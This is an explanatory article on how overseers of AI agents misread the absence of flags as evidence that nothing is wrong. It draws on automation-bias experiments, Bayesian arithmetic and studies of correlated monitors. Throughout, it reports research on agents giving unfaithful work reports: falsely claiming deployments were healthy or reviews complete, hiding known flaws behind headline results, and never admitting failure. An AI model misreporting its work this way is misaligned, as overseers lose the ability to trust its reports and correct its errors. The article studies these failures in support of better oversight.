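# When overseers treat an AI system's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong

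## What does it mean to rely on an AI system's silence?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The overseer is the person whose job is to notice and correct the agent's failures while it is in use. Overseers seldom follow every action. They read a summary at the end and look closer when something prompts them to, so they often rely on the absence of any reported problem. Researchers studied the same situation in cockpits, hospitals and simulated factories long before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

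Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a web service and deploy it to production. After an hour, the agent reports that production is "deployed and healthy". No test has failed, no warning has appeared, and the agent has asked nothing, so the developer has to decide whether to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real report with those words from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. The healthy result came from an older version of the software, which was still running, and the new build had not started. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from the collection and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. A developer therefore takes a real risk by never checking, though checking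 every time would use up much of the time the agent saved.

### Flags, silence and two kinds of error

A flag is any signal that calls for human attention: an alert, a warning, a question, a blocked action or an admitted problem. Silence is the absence of a flag where the overseer could have received one. A quiet room is silent in this sense only if it has a smoke detector. People then treat the quiet as evidence that nothing is wrong, and may even use it to rule out a gas leak, which the detector cannot sense.

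A report of success, even a long one, also counts as silence because it requires nothing from the overseer. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and sorted the incomplete reviews by what the agents then wrote. Some agents admitted the gap, some didn't mention it, and some falsely claimed to have completed the review. An overseer who waits for a flag gets one only when the agent admits the gap, and a false claim of completion gives the overseer an extra reason not to look.

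People can make two kinds of error with such systems. An omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a wrong flag or recommendation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both in an experiment with 120 medical students on a simulated prescribing system. Students made an omission error when they failed to detect a prescribing error and a commission error when they accepted a false alert.

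Psychologists group the two under automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, reproduces the definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The person relies on the system's output instead of looking for information themselves. In *Deciding with the machine*, an editorial on nursing, Limongi (2026) imagines a novice nurse who sees a patient getting slightly worse but puts off telling anyone because "the system did not flag anything".

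In a companion scene, an experienced nurse receives the third sepsis alert of the night for patients who look stable on examination. After weeks of false positives, the nurse dismisses these alerts by reflex. This is alert fatigue, which means paying less attention to alerts after receiving many that were unimportant or false. Although the term is widely used, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, call the concept poorly defined. They separate two mechanisms that it might cover, overload from the amount and complexity of the work and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. A later review, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, set out to harmonise the definition and found that much of the literature gives no formal one.

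### Compliance and reliance

The nurse who dismisses alerts is responding to the system's warnings, while the nurse who waits for one is responding to its silence. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Joachim Meyer (2001) had students sort items in a task that resembled running a production line, aided by a two-state warning indicator. Meyer varied how valid the warning was and how close it was to what the students were judging. The students only partly adjusted to the warning's validity. They kept responding to worthless warnings to the end, especially when the warning was part of the display they had to read anyway. From these results, Meyer tentatively suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions: compliance, which is how people respond to a warning, and reliance, which is how they respond to its absence.

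*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) bases a general analysis on the distinction between compliance and reliance. Its example is a simplified cockpit system with a light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by acting against the ice when the light comes on, and relies on the system by taking no precaution when the light stays off. A pilot can show high compliance but low reliance by acting on every warning and still watching the engine instruments while the light is off.

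Both words describe behaviour without specifying its cause. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, value this feature of the terms because people sometimes report high trust in a system but work without it, or report low trust but rely on it under pressure. They add that reliance is often tacit. A pilot who does nothing while the light is off may trust the light, be busy with the radio, or have forgotten about ice.

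Reliance is hard to observe in a single case, so experimenters measure it by comparison. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* had people do a task first by hand and then with an alarm system. For each condition, the experimenters computed the criterion *c*, a measure from signal detection theory of how much evidence a person needs before declaring a problem. They defined reliance as the difference between a person's *c* in the manual round and their *c* when the system showed green, and compliance as the corresponding difference when it showed red. Without the manual round, an experimenter could mistake someone who generally needs a lot of evidence for someone who relies on the green light.

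Reliance, as defined here, is not in itself a fault. A pilot with a good ice detector should rely on it, because checking anyway would take attention away from flying. Calling reliance "over-reliance" is a further judgement, and Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word can suggest the wrong cause. It may lead managers to retrain people or change procedures, although several different mechanisms can produce the same missed problem and training does not address all of them.

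Crossing the state of the work with the state of the system gives four cases.

| | The system raises a flag | The system is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **There is a fault** | Correct flag. An overseer who complies can deal with the fault. | Miss. An overseer who relies lets the fault through: an omission error. |
| **There is no fault** | False alarm. An overseer who complies acts for nothing: a commission error. | Correct silence. An overseer who relies saves the effort of checking. |

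The overseer can see whether the system has raised an alert but has to guess whether something is wrong. An omission error therefore takes two failures, a miss by the system and reliance by the person. Experience corrects misplaced trust in alerts more readily than misplaced trust in silence, because anyone who follows up a false alarm soon finds out that it was false, whereas a miss stays hidden until something breaks or somebody looks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records 22 incidents in one personal-assistant agent system over eight weeks. The silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the system's ordinary output caught roughly 70% of them. Wu included only incidents that had a silent phase, so the record helps explain how silence comes about but cannot show how common it is.

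### Five things silence can mean

The right-hand column of the table hides more than two possibilities, because a miss can come about in several ways. For an overseer looking at a finished task with no flags, any of these may be true:

1. Nothing is wrong. An agent repairs a function, the tests pass, and the function works.
2. Nothing ever checks for this kind of fault. An agent reviewing a code repository leaves one file unopened, and the defect is in that file.
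3. A check covered the fault and missed it. A tool returns a plausible wrong number, and the agent carries the number into its next step.
4. The agent found the fault and did not report it. A research agent writes in its self-review that a comparison is broken, then opens its abstract with the result of that comparison.
5. Something reported the fault and the message never arrived. An agent's message gateway goes down, and a quiet-hours filter suppresses the alarm.

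Faults that nothing checks for are easy to underrate, because a long list of passing checks looks like coverage. Wu's system had 827 automated governance checks. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, in 12 cases because nobody had thought of that kind of problem. A check can also record a pass without testing anything. In the same system, 67 checks had their code in a field that the checking program did not read. For months, the program ran an empty instruction for each one and recorded a pass.

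Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files for agents to review, then used the transcripts to see which lines each agent had read. This let them distinguish defects an agent had read but not noticed from those it had not fully read. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time when they had not, so catching a defect depended mostly on opening the right file.

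An agent can examine a faulty result and still miss the fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) gave agents faulty results from their tools. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure somewhat overstates how well they detected faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly, so some of their catches may have come from general suspicion.

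From outside, a fault that an agent overlooked looks the same as one it left out of its report. In the remaining 16.8% of cases where Smyth's agents had read the evidence and reported no defect, an overseer cannot tell from the transcript alone which happened. The clearest evidence of omission comes from agents that wrote the problem down. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs in which agents carried a scientific study from idea to written report. In 660 of them (82.5%), the agent identified a critical flaw during its self-review and then reported the unrevised conclusion. An automated judge assigned these labels, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in this family of labels than in the others, so the exact share may be off. The pattern also differs from ordinary concealment because the admission was often in the run's own files, where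 an overseer who read only the headline result would miss it.

Messages that fail to arrive are an old engineering problem, and Wu's record includes several. During a nine-hour outage of the system's message gateway, three alarms failed: a filter for quiet hours suppressed one, another component logged a warning without alerting anybody, and a restart script reported success without checking that the restart had worked. In a different incident, an alert did reach the operator, but each program along the way had removed part of the explanation. The alert contained only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" and left out the actual cause, an exhausted quota at a model provider, so it was of almost no use to the operator.

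An overseer who has only the system's silence to go on cannot tell which repair it needs, because that depends on why the system was silent. Adding a test helps when nothing checks for a kind of fault, but not when a filter blocks the alarm. An agent that is better at spotting errors will miss fewer wrong numbers, but it may still leave a known flaw out of its report.

### Three sources of flags

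Unlike the ice detector in the cockpit example, which has no part in flying the aircraft, an AI agent often does the work and also decides whether to ask a question or admit a problem in its report. One agent in *SWE-chat*, for example, paused to confirm which workflow the user preferred. Some of an agent's silence is deliberate and reasonable. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses agents that share one busy human and lack a piece of information. Once an agent has done everything it can without that information, the best policy depends on how many searches have failed, with two thresholds determining whether it should search again or ask. An agent following that policy can be right to keep quiet while a requirement is still unresolved, so silence partway through a task is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

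Flags can also come from a second automated checker that reads the agent's work. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a work report with the record of what the agent did. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, so about 13% passed without a flag. When they simply asked the same underlying model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.71%, so about 40% passed. An overseer who knows only that "another AI checked it" does not know which kind of check was used.

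The remaining source is ordinary software checks, such as compilers, tests and health checks, which catch many defects. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes how an AI agent wrote an entire operating system, and reports 113 defects in the system itself during development. Forty surfaced when the agent tried to build the program, mostly because the compiler rejected the code, and a check that starts up the machine caught another 18. Many others were silent defects, which produce no error message, failed check or other outward sign. One multiplication instruction was wrong, but this went unnoticed because the code that wrote data and the code that read it back used the same wrong formula, so the two errors cancelled out.

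That defect shows the weakness of counting sources of flags as if they were independent. When an agent misreads a requirement and then writes its own tests, the tests can inherit the misreading. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend their own earlier work, found that agents stop once their own tests pass, and that a pass is weak evidence of how the code will do on tests the agents cannot see. Human-designed tests have the same weakness. One component in Wu's system looked for a file in three wrong places, and for five days it fell back to a cruder mode. Its tests passed throughout, because their author had made the same mistake about the file's location when laying out the test files. Silence from three sources is much stronger evidence when the sources would fail for different reasons.

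### Is silence good evidence, and do people overrate it?

How well an AI system's silence indicates that nothing is wrong depends on how often faults occur and how many of them go unflagged. An overseer can measure this by checking a sample of unflagged cases. Whether overseers give silence too much weight is a separate question, which requires comparing how much they check with how much checking the evidence warrants.

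Whether an overseer relies too much on an agent's silence depends partly on how often the agent fails silently. An overseer who accepts work unread may be acting sensibly if the agent almost never fails this way, even if the occasional fault slips through. But if the agent often fails silently, checking half of its work may still be too little. Counting missed faults is not enough to distinguish these cases, and neither is complaining that people "trust AI too much".

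The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) show how easily people confuse the two questions. Twelve regular users of generative AI recalled times when they had accepted output without examining it carefully. One said they did not go through much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". Another had checked at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This user's reasoning is partly sound, because a run of good work is some evidence about the next piece. Whether they relaxed too much depends on how many of the earlier successes they had checked and how often the agent's unflagged work was wrong.

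## How strong is silence as evidence?

Silence is evidence that a task is sound only to the extent that the system stays silent more often on sound tasks than on faulty ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance of a fault given silence. The calculation uses the base rate (the share of all tasks that contain a fault), the miss rate (the share of faulty tasks that the system does not flag), and the false alarm rate (the share of sound tasks that it does flag).

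### Bayes' rule with 1,000 tasks

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, 50 of which contain a fault. The system flags 60% of the faulty tasks and 10% of the sound ones. These numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Sound** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The silent pile holds 875 tasks, of which 20 are faulty, so the chance of a fault given silence is 2.3%. The general formula divides the silent faulty tasks by all the silent tasks:

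chance of a fault given silence = (base rate × miss rate) ÷ [(base rate × miss rate) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)]

With the numbers above, that is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.855).

The system missed those 20 faulty tasks, which are 40% of all the faults, yet a vendor could truthfully advertise that 97.7% of unflagged work is sound. That figure makes the system look better than it is, because most of it comes from the base rate. If the system never flagged anything, 95% of the unflagged tasks would still be sound.

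Writing the rule with odds separates the effect of the system's silence from the rate of faults in the work. The odds of a fault are the ratio of faulty tasks to sound ones, here 50 to 950, or 1 to 19.

odds of a fault after silence = odds before × [miss rate ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)]

The multiplier is 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.44, which lowers the odds of a fault to about 1 to 43. On harder work, where 300 tasks in 1,000 are faulty, the same multiplier means that 120 of the 750 tasks on which the system stays silent are faulty, or 16%. An overseer who moves a trusted system to harder work therefore can't assume that its silence is as reassuring as before, even if it catches faults just as well.

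A multiplier near zero makes silence strong evidence that nothing is wrong, and a multiplier of 1 makes it worthless as evidence. Above 1, silence is evidence of a problem. That could happen with an agent that asks questions when it understands a task well enough to see the ambiguities, but asks none when it has completely misread the task.

The rates in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* show that the multiplier can vary a lot within one set of agents. If treating a tool's result as a problem counts as a flag, the multiplier is about 0.12 for explicit errors and 0.56 for plausible wrong values. Few overseers have such figures for their own systems. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which applies Bayes' rule to an AI's verdicts, first assumes that the error rates are known. It notes that in practice someone generally has to estimate them from cases that a human has also verified.

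### Faults the system cannot detect

A single miss rate is an average over different kinds of fault. Suppose the system in the example flags all 30 faults of the kinds it checks for and none of the other 20, because nothing checks for those. The miss rate is still 40%. Silence now rules out the checked kinds completely, but the chance of an unchecked fault was 2.0% before the overseer heard anything and is 2.3% afterwards. (It rises slightly because the flags removed 125 tasks, none of which had an unchecked fault.)

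If a system's flags are unrelated to a kind of fault, its silence doesn't change the odds of that fault. A smoke detector doesn't respond to gas, for example, so its silence multiplies the odds of a gas leak by exactly 1.

The lack of an admission of failure from the agent itself can be just as uninformative. In *CURA* (2026), a study of an agent that operates a desktop computer, the agent ended none of its 71 failed runs by declaring failure. It fully solved about four in five tasks, so an overseer who saw no such declaration would still face a roughly one-in-five chance that the run had failed.

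Some instruments produce the same blank result whether they found nothing or could not check, which Wu warns gives false reassurance. The 60-day failure in Wu's record was a backup to an external drive that kept failing with a permission error. The system's data collectors now record a refusal of access as a finding.

### How small risks add up

A 2.3% chance of a fault may be acceptable for one task, but overseers usually accept many silent tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one fault among *n* silent tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ, which is about 50% for 30 tasks and 90% for 100. The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a less than 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error.

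Real agents break the convenient assumption of independence in several ways. They sometimes repair an earlier mistake, which makes a long run safer than the formula suggests, but they also build on mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first error and rarely caught their own errors, though the paper cautions that harder tasks may explain part of such patterns.

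*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models. For one model, Qwen3 30B, the formula used the success rate on short tasks to predict 33.0% success on tasks about four times as long, but the actual rate was 22.2%. The paper takes this as a sign that errors make further errors more likely. But the average over all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, whereas applying the formula to the short-task average would give about 34%. This comparison is rough because averaging mixes strong models with weak ones, but it suggests that the formula can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

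Researchers also disagree about whether risk grows or shrinks as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%. Ord later concluded instead that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) showed that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot support that conclusion. Agents tend to fail early on hard tasks, which leaves mostly easy ones running, so the overall failure rate can fall even when it is constant within every task.

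Zhao then had two open models do the same steps, either as a whole task or as the first half of a task twice as long. In all four experiments the models were less accurate on those steps when the task was longer, and the longer lists of input seemed to account for the largest part of the difference. The task was artificial, but the result is a reason not to estimate errors on a long job by scaling up the error rate from short ones.

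An overseer should expect 20 faults in the 875 silent tasks whether or not the faults are independent. But if all 20 come from one misread instruction, most batches of 30 tasks will contain none and a few will contain many. Checking one of those few could uncover the whole problem, but checking any other batch would find nothing and make the overseer more confident.

### Second checks that miss the same cases

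A second checker makes silence stronger evidence if it catches faults that the first one misses. In the example, the system misses 20 of the 50 faults. A second checker that also misses 40% of faults, independently of the first, would leave 8 undetected. If it misses exactly the same faults as the first, all 20 remain undetected, even though two systems report nothing wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between. If two checkers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

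share of faults both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

If one checker misses 10% of faults and another misses 5%, together they miss 0.5% when their misses are independent, and as much as 5% when the first checker misses every fault the second does. Knowing each checker's miss rate therefore leaves a tenfold uncertainty about how many faults they miss together.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation in 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. One of their methods used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the 50-fault example, a correlation of 0.36 would leave about 12 faults and 0.26 about 11, so choosing a checker from another family would catch roughly one more. The benefit in the experiment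 was similarly small. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families, and with another kind of probe the cross-family pairs did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An overseer choosing a second checker should therefore consider its accuracy before its model family.

More accurate checkers tend to be less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as capability rises. Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more checkers. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about two votes'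 worth of independent information.

The evidence on code and text review is a little more encouraging. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the defects that pairs of reviews found. The overlap was 52.2% when the same model did both reviews and 37–46% when different models did them, so switching models turned up more new defects. But these figures cover only the defects that reviewers caught, and two reviewers can catch different defects while both missing the same kind of defect.

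Checkers can share an error even when their code looks quite different. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. It calculated seven totals by two separate routes and stopped if they disagreed. The routes agreed on all seven, but three totals were wrong. The worst was the number of objects that were still in orbit according to only one catalogue, which the program calculated as 932 instead of about 220. Both routes used the same list of codes for objects that had left orbit and treated every other code as "still in orbit", including the code for docking. For example, one catalogue ended its record of the spacecraft Gemini 8 when it docked with another vehicle, while the other recorded its landing. The program counted this as a contradiction, although both catalogues were right.

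Rovai then showed the faulty code to three Claude models and asked for a second way to calculate the total, in most conditions asking explicitly for an independent one. Of 75 attempts, 72 returned the same wrong total, 932. Supplying the catalogue's own definitions of the codes hardly helped, since 29 of those 30 attempts also returned 932. The test covered one task and one developer's models, so the rate may not carry over to other work, but it shows that asking for an independent check is not enough to get one. Research from the 1980s that Rovai cites established that separately written programs can also fail on the same inputs without sharing any code, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

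In the worst case, a second check slightly increases errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers that vote on an answer. In one case in ten, something misleads most of them at once. If the same thing always misleads the checker too, checking every answer raises the error rate from 11.57% to 11.80%, even though the checker is right 98% of the time in ordinary cases.

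The overseer is also a second checker. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI can still make a laboratory safer. If a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, together they miss only 6%, as long as their errors are independent. Radpour recognises that this no longer holds when people defer to the AI. A person who looks only where the AI raises a flag can catch at most 70% of the hazards, compared with the 80% they would catch alone.

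### When should an overseer check anyway?

A small remaining risk may not be worth the cost of removing it. Checking a silent case pays when

(chance of a fault given silence) × (chance that the check finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $10 and finds half of the faults. Checking all 875 silent tasks would cost $8,750 and find 10 faults, or $875 per fault found. The overseer should check the tasks if catching a fault avoids a loss of more than $875, and otherwise accept the work. On the harder work described earlier, where 16% of silent tasks are faulty, the threshold falls to $125.

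The loss avoided by finding a fault can be much smaller than the damage the fault causes. Discovering that an agent has deleted a database does not restore the data, and repairs cost money. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes that expense in a model of a worker who redoes the task after finding an error. The model also allows checking to cost more as it becomes more thorough. Under one of its cost functions, the last increment of detection costs twice as much as the first, so it may be best to check only part of the work. Where the worst loss would ruin the organisation, the average loss is a poor guide and a lower threshold makes sense.

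*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers against such a threshold as they reviewed a draft with nine financial figures. Looking up all nine took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so a full check saved time on average once the chance of an error exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. The experimenters told the reviewers the true error rate. Their checking increased with that rate, but less sharply than the threshold rule requires. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing would take almost the same time on average, 54% of the reviewers checked every figure. The experiment shows how to compare behaviour with a threshold, but it isn't evidence of how people behave.

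Some systems give a score instead of a simple flag. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy then has two thresholds, found by comparing the expected loss from each action. The overseer accepts work at one end of the scale, rejects it at the other, and runs a careful check in between.

The threshold can also be used to define under-intervention. An overseer under-intervenes when they leave silent work unchecked even though checking is expected to save more than it costs. By this definition, an overseer who checks none of the 875 tasks acts correctly if catching a fault saves $500, even though 20 faults get through, but under-intervenes if catching a fault saves $5,000. An overseer over-intervenes when they spend more on checking than it is expected to save.

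### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most overseers have no figures to put into this rule. They reason more loosely that if something had gone wrong, they would have heard. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of inference in *Relying on Others* (2010), mainly in connection with news. In the Illinois Times, Goldberg recalls a friend who denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply worldwide, because he would have heard about it by now. It had fallen, but the news had given it little coverage. The same reasoning is sound when someone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower collapsed concludes that it is still standing.

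*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a paper in the journal *Episteme*, sets out the five conditions that Goldberg places on such an inference. Each has a counterpart in the oversight of an agent:

- A source exists that is disposed to report on this kind of matter. For an agent's work, that could be a test or a monitor for the kind of fault in question.
- The source reliably uncovers and publicises such information. The monitor detects most of these faults and raises a flag.
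- Enough time has passed for the source to find out and report. A quiet minute after a deployment is too short if the fault appears only under heavy traffic.
- The person has received no report.
- The person would have come across a report if there had been one. This fails when a filter blocks the alarm or nobody reads the channel.

The overseer's miss rate depends on coverage, timing and receptivity. If a monitor detects 90% of faults, flags 90% of those in time, and gets 90% of these flags through to the overseer, then only 73% of faults reach the overseer. The effective miss rate is therefore 27%, although the monitor fails to detect only 10% of faults.

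Goldberg's conditions leave out the base rate, or how common the event is. If half of all tasks are faulty, and a system misses 10% of faults and raises false alarms on 10% of sound tasks, there is still a 10% chance of a fault when it stays silent. Good coverage makes silence informative, but when an event is rare, confidence that it hasn't happened may come more from its rarity than from the silence. A person with no access to news could safely assume that the Eiffel Tower is standing, because famous towers hardly ever collapse.

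Goldberg also distinguishes knowing that nothing has happened from being justified in believing it. Knowledge requires that the five conditions hold and that the belief is not true merely by luck. Justification depends on whether the person is sensitive to the circumstances that make the conditions likely to hold. Suppose a normally reliable newspaper cannot publish for an hour, and during that hour a reader infers from its silence that no war has broken out. The reader is justified in believing this but does not know it, even if there is no war.

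The *Episteme* paper contrasts this with the case of Jim, a white worker in Detroit in the 1980s. Jim hears that the police routinely stop Black drivers without good reason, but dismisses the claim because he assumes the local newspaper would have reported it. Racial injustice made the newspaper a poor source on that subject and also kept Jim from seeing how poor it was. Reliable coverage of sport or the weather would not have justified his inference. Nikolaj Pedersen and Jesper Kallestrup, in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (2013), extend Goldberg's account from people and newspapers to sources such as eyesight, which make evidence available without reporting anything. Their version fits automated monitors well.

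An overseer who intervenes too little is not always to blame. Relying on a monitor that has worked well for a year may be entirely justified, even if it fails without warning and the overseer then checks too little. But relying on it without ever having asked whether it covers the relevant kind of fault is not justified, even when the work turns out to be sound.

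## Do people miss more errors when an alert system stays silent than when they have none?

In most experiments that compare the two, people miss more errors when an alert system stays silent. Researchers present the same problem both without an alert system and with one that fails to flag it. The effect varies widely in size and almost disappears in some groups of clinicians.

### A flight simulator with a silent monitor

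In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick set the pattern for this research by having eighty students use a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the monitor was highly reliable but could fail, and that the gauges were always right.

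The monitor gave no alert for six of the 100 events. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the monitor missed about 41% of those six, while students without it missed 3%. Both groups could see the events on the same instruments, so the events' difficulty cannot explain the difference.

The aided students underestimated the monitor. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the experiment, records that they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Even so, they did not watch the gauges closely enough to make up for the misses they expected.

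Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses on average, and students without it gave 83.68. According to the paper's abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this describes the events on which the monitor failed. The aided total includes six events on which the monitor gave a false instruction, which students followed about two-thirds of the time. The monitor was right often enough to outweigh the errors students made when it missed an event or gave a false instruction.

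### Prescribing errors without an alert

David Lyell and colleagues made the same comparison in medicine in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). Each of their 120 medical students prescribed for nine fictional patients, working from a list of three or eight medicines. Every list contained one medicine that the patient should not receive. A clinical pharmacist judged that prescribing it would be a potentially lethal error in one case and a serious error in five others.

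The students did three scenarios with no alert system and three in which the system correctly flagged the error. In the remaining three, the system did not flag the error and falsely flagged a safe medicine. Randomly assigning scenarios to conditions made the errors about equally hard in each.

| | No alert system | Alert on the real error | No alert on the real error, false alert on a safe medicine |
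|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed the real error** | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| **Left out a safe medicine** | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The share of errors that the students missed was 28.7 percentage points higher when the alert system stayed silent than when they had none. They had been told that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should "always double check" with the drug reference built into the software. Longer lists and interruptions did not reliably change the effect.

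The 77.8% figure may reflect more than the system's silence, because the system also raised a false alert in those scenarios. A student who had just dealt with that alert may have thought the problem was solved, especially after several scenarios that each contained exactly one error. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the false alert and the silence. In the flight simulator, however, people missed far more events when the monitor was silent and gave no false alert, so the effect does not require one.

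The participants were also beginners. Most rated their knowledge of medicines as fair, and fewer than 6% had any training in electronic prescribing. Experienced prescribers might trust their own judgement more. But they would also catch more errors unaided than these students, who missed nearly half, so their performance could fall further if they checked less carefully.

The system was wrong in half the scenarios in which it was switched on, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Frequent failures give people more chances to become suspicious, so the experiment may understate how much people rely on a system that rarely fails. It may also overstate reliance, because no patient could be harmed, so the students had less reason to be careful than a doctor on a ward.

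### How much must an alert system catch to be worth having?

An alert system can lower the total number of missed errors even if its silence makes people miss more of the errors it does not flag. Suppose it flags a share *r* of all errors. With the rates from the prescribing experiment,

share of errors missed with the system = 8.3% × *r* + 77.8% × (1 − *r*)

People without a system miss 49.1%. The system therefore breaks even when

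*r* = (77.8 − 49.1) ÷ (77.8 − 8.3) = 0.41

so it lowers total misses if it catches more than about 41% of errors. If there are 1,000 errors and the system flags 800, people miss about 222 of them instead of 491. The benefit falls entirely on the flagged errors. Of the 200 that the system does not flag, people miss about 156, compared with 98 if they had no system at all. A patient whose prescription contains a kind of error that the system doesn't cover would be safer in a hospital without alerts.

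People probably react differently to silence from a system that catches 95% of errors than from one that catches 40%, but this calculation assumes they react the same way. *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which 30 readers interpreted 120 chest X-rays and then looked again with either a high-accuracy or a low-accuracy AI. The readers changed their conclusions more often with the high-accuracy AI. If the same holds for silence, people will miss a larger share of the unflagged errors as a system improves.

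An alert system that catches more than 55.5% of errors would reduce the number people miss, however they react to its silence. That threshold assumes the worst case, in which people miss every unflagged error. If they ignored the silence completely, they would miss 49.1% of unflagged errors, the same rate as without the system, and the system would help however few errors it caught. A system that flags nine errors in ten would leave people missing 17.5% of errors in the worst case, much less than 49.1%.

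The calculation also counts every error equally, so a system that catches many trivial errors but stays silent about the lethal ones could pass the threshold and still do harm. It leaves out the harm from false alerts, which led students to withhold a safe medicine in nearly two-thirds of the scenarios with such alerts.

### Cancers the computer did not mark

Radiology has a long record of the same problem because breast screening services adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) early. This software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the reader to examine. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 British readers 60 cases, half of them with cancer. They deliberately chose many cancer cases on which the tool had failed. It had marked nothing on nine and only the wrong places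 on another 11. A separate group of 19 readers then judged the same cases without the tool.

For the nine cancers the tool did not mark, readers who had the tool decided to recall the woman for further tests 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. Experienced judges considered six of the 30 cancers practically invisible on film. Excluding those six, the recall rates for unmarked cancers were 33% with the tool and 54% without it.

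The gap was smaller when the tool had marked the wrong places (53% with the tool and 66% without) than when it had marked nothing, although the cancers in the two groups were different. The larger gap when it marked nothing is a second reason to doubt that the false alert alone produced the result in the prescribing experiment.

Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the surprising results of the first. The unaided readers recalled more women of every kind, including 90% of those with cancers the tool had marked correctly, against 81% for readers with the tool, and 14% of healthy women, against 10%. They may have been more willing to recall anyone. But the gap between the groups was nine percentage points for correctly marked cancers and 25 for unmarked ones, so this willingness probably explains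 only part of the difference.

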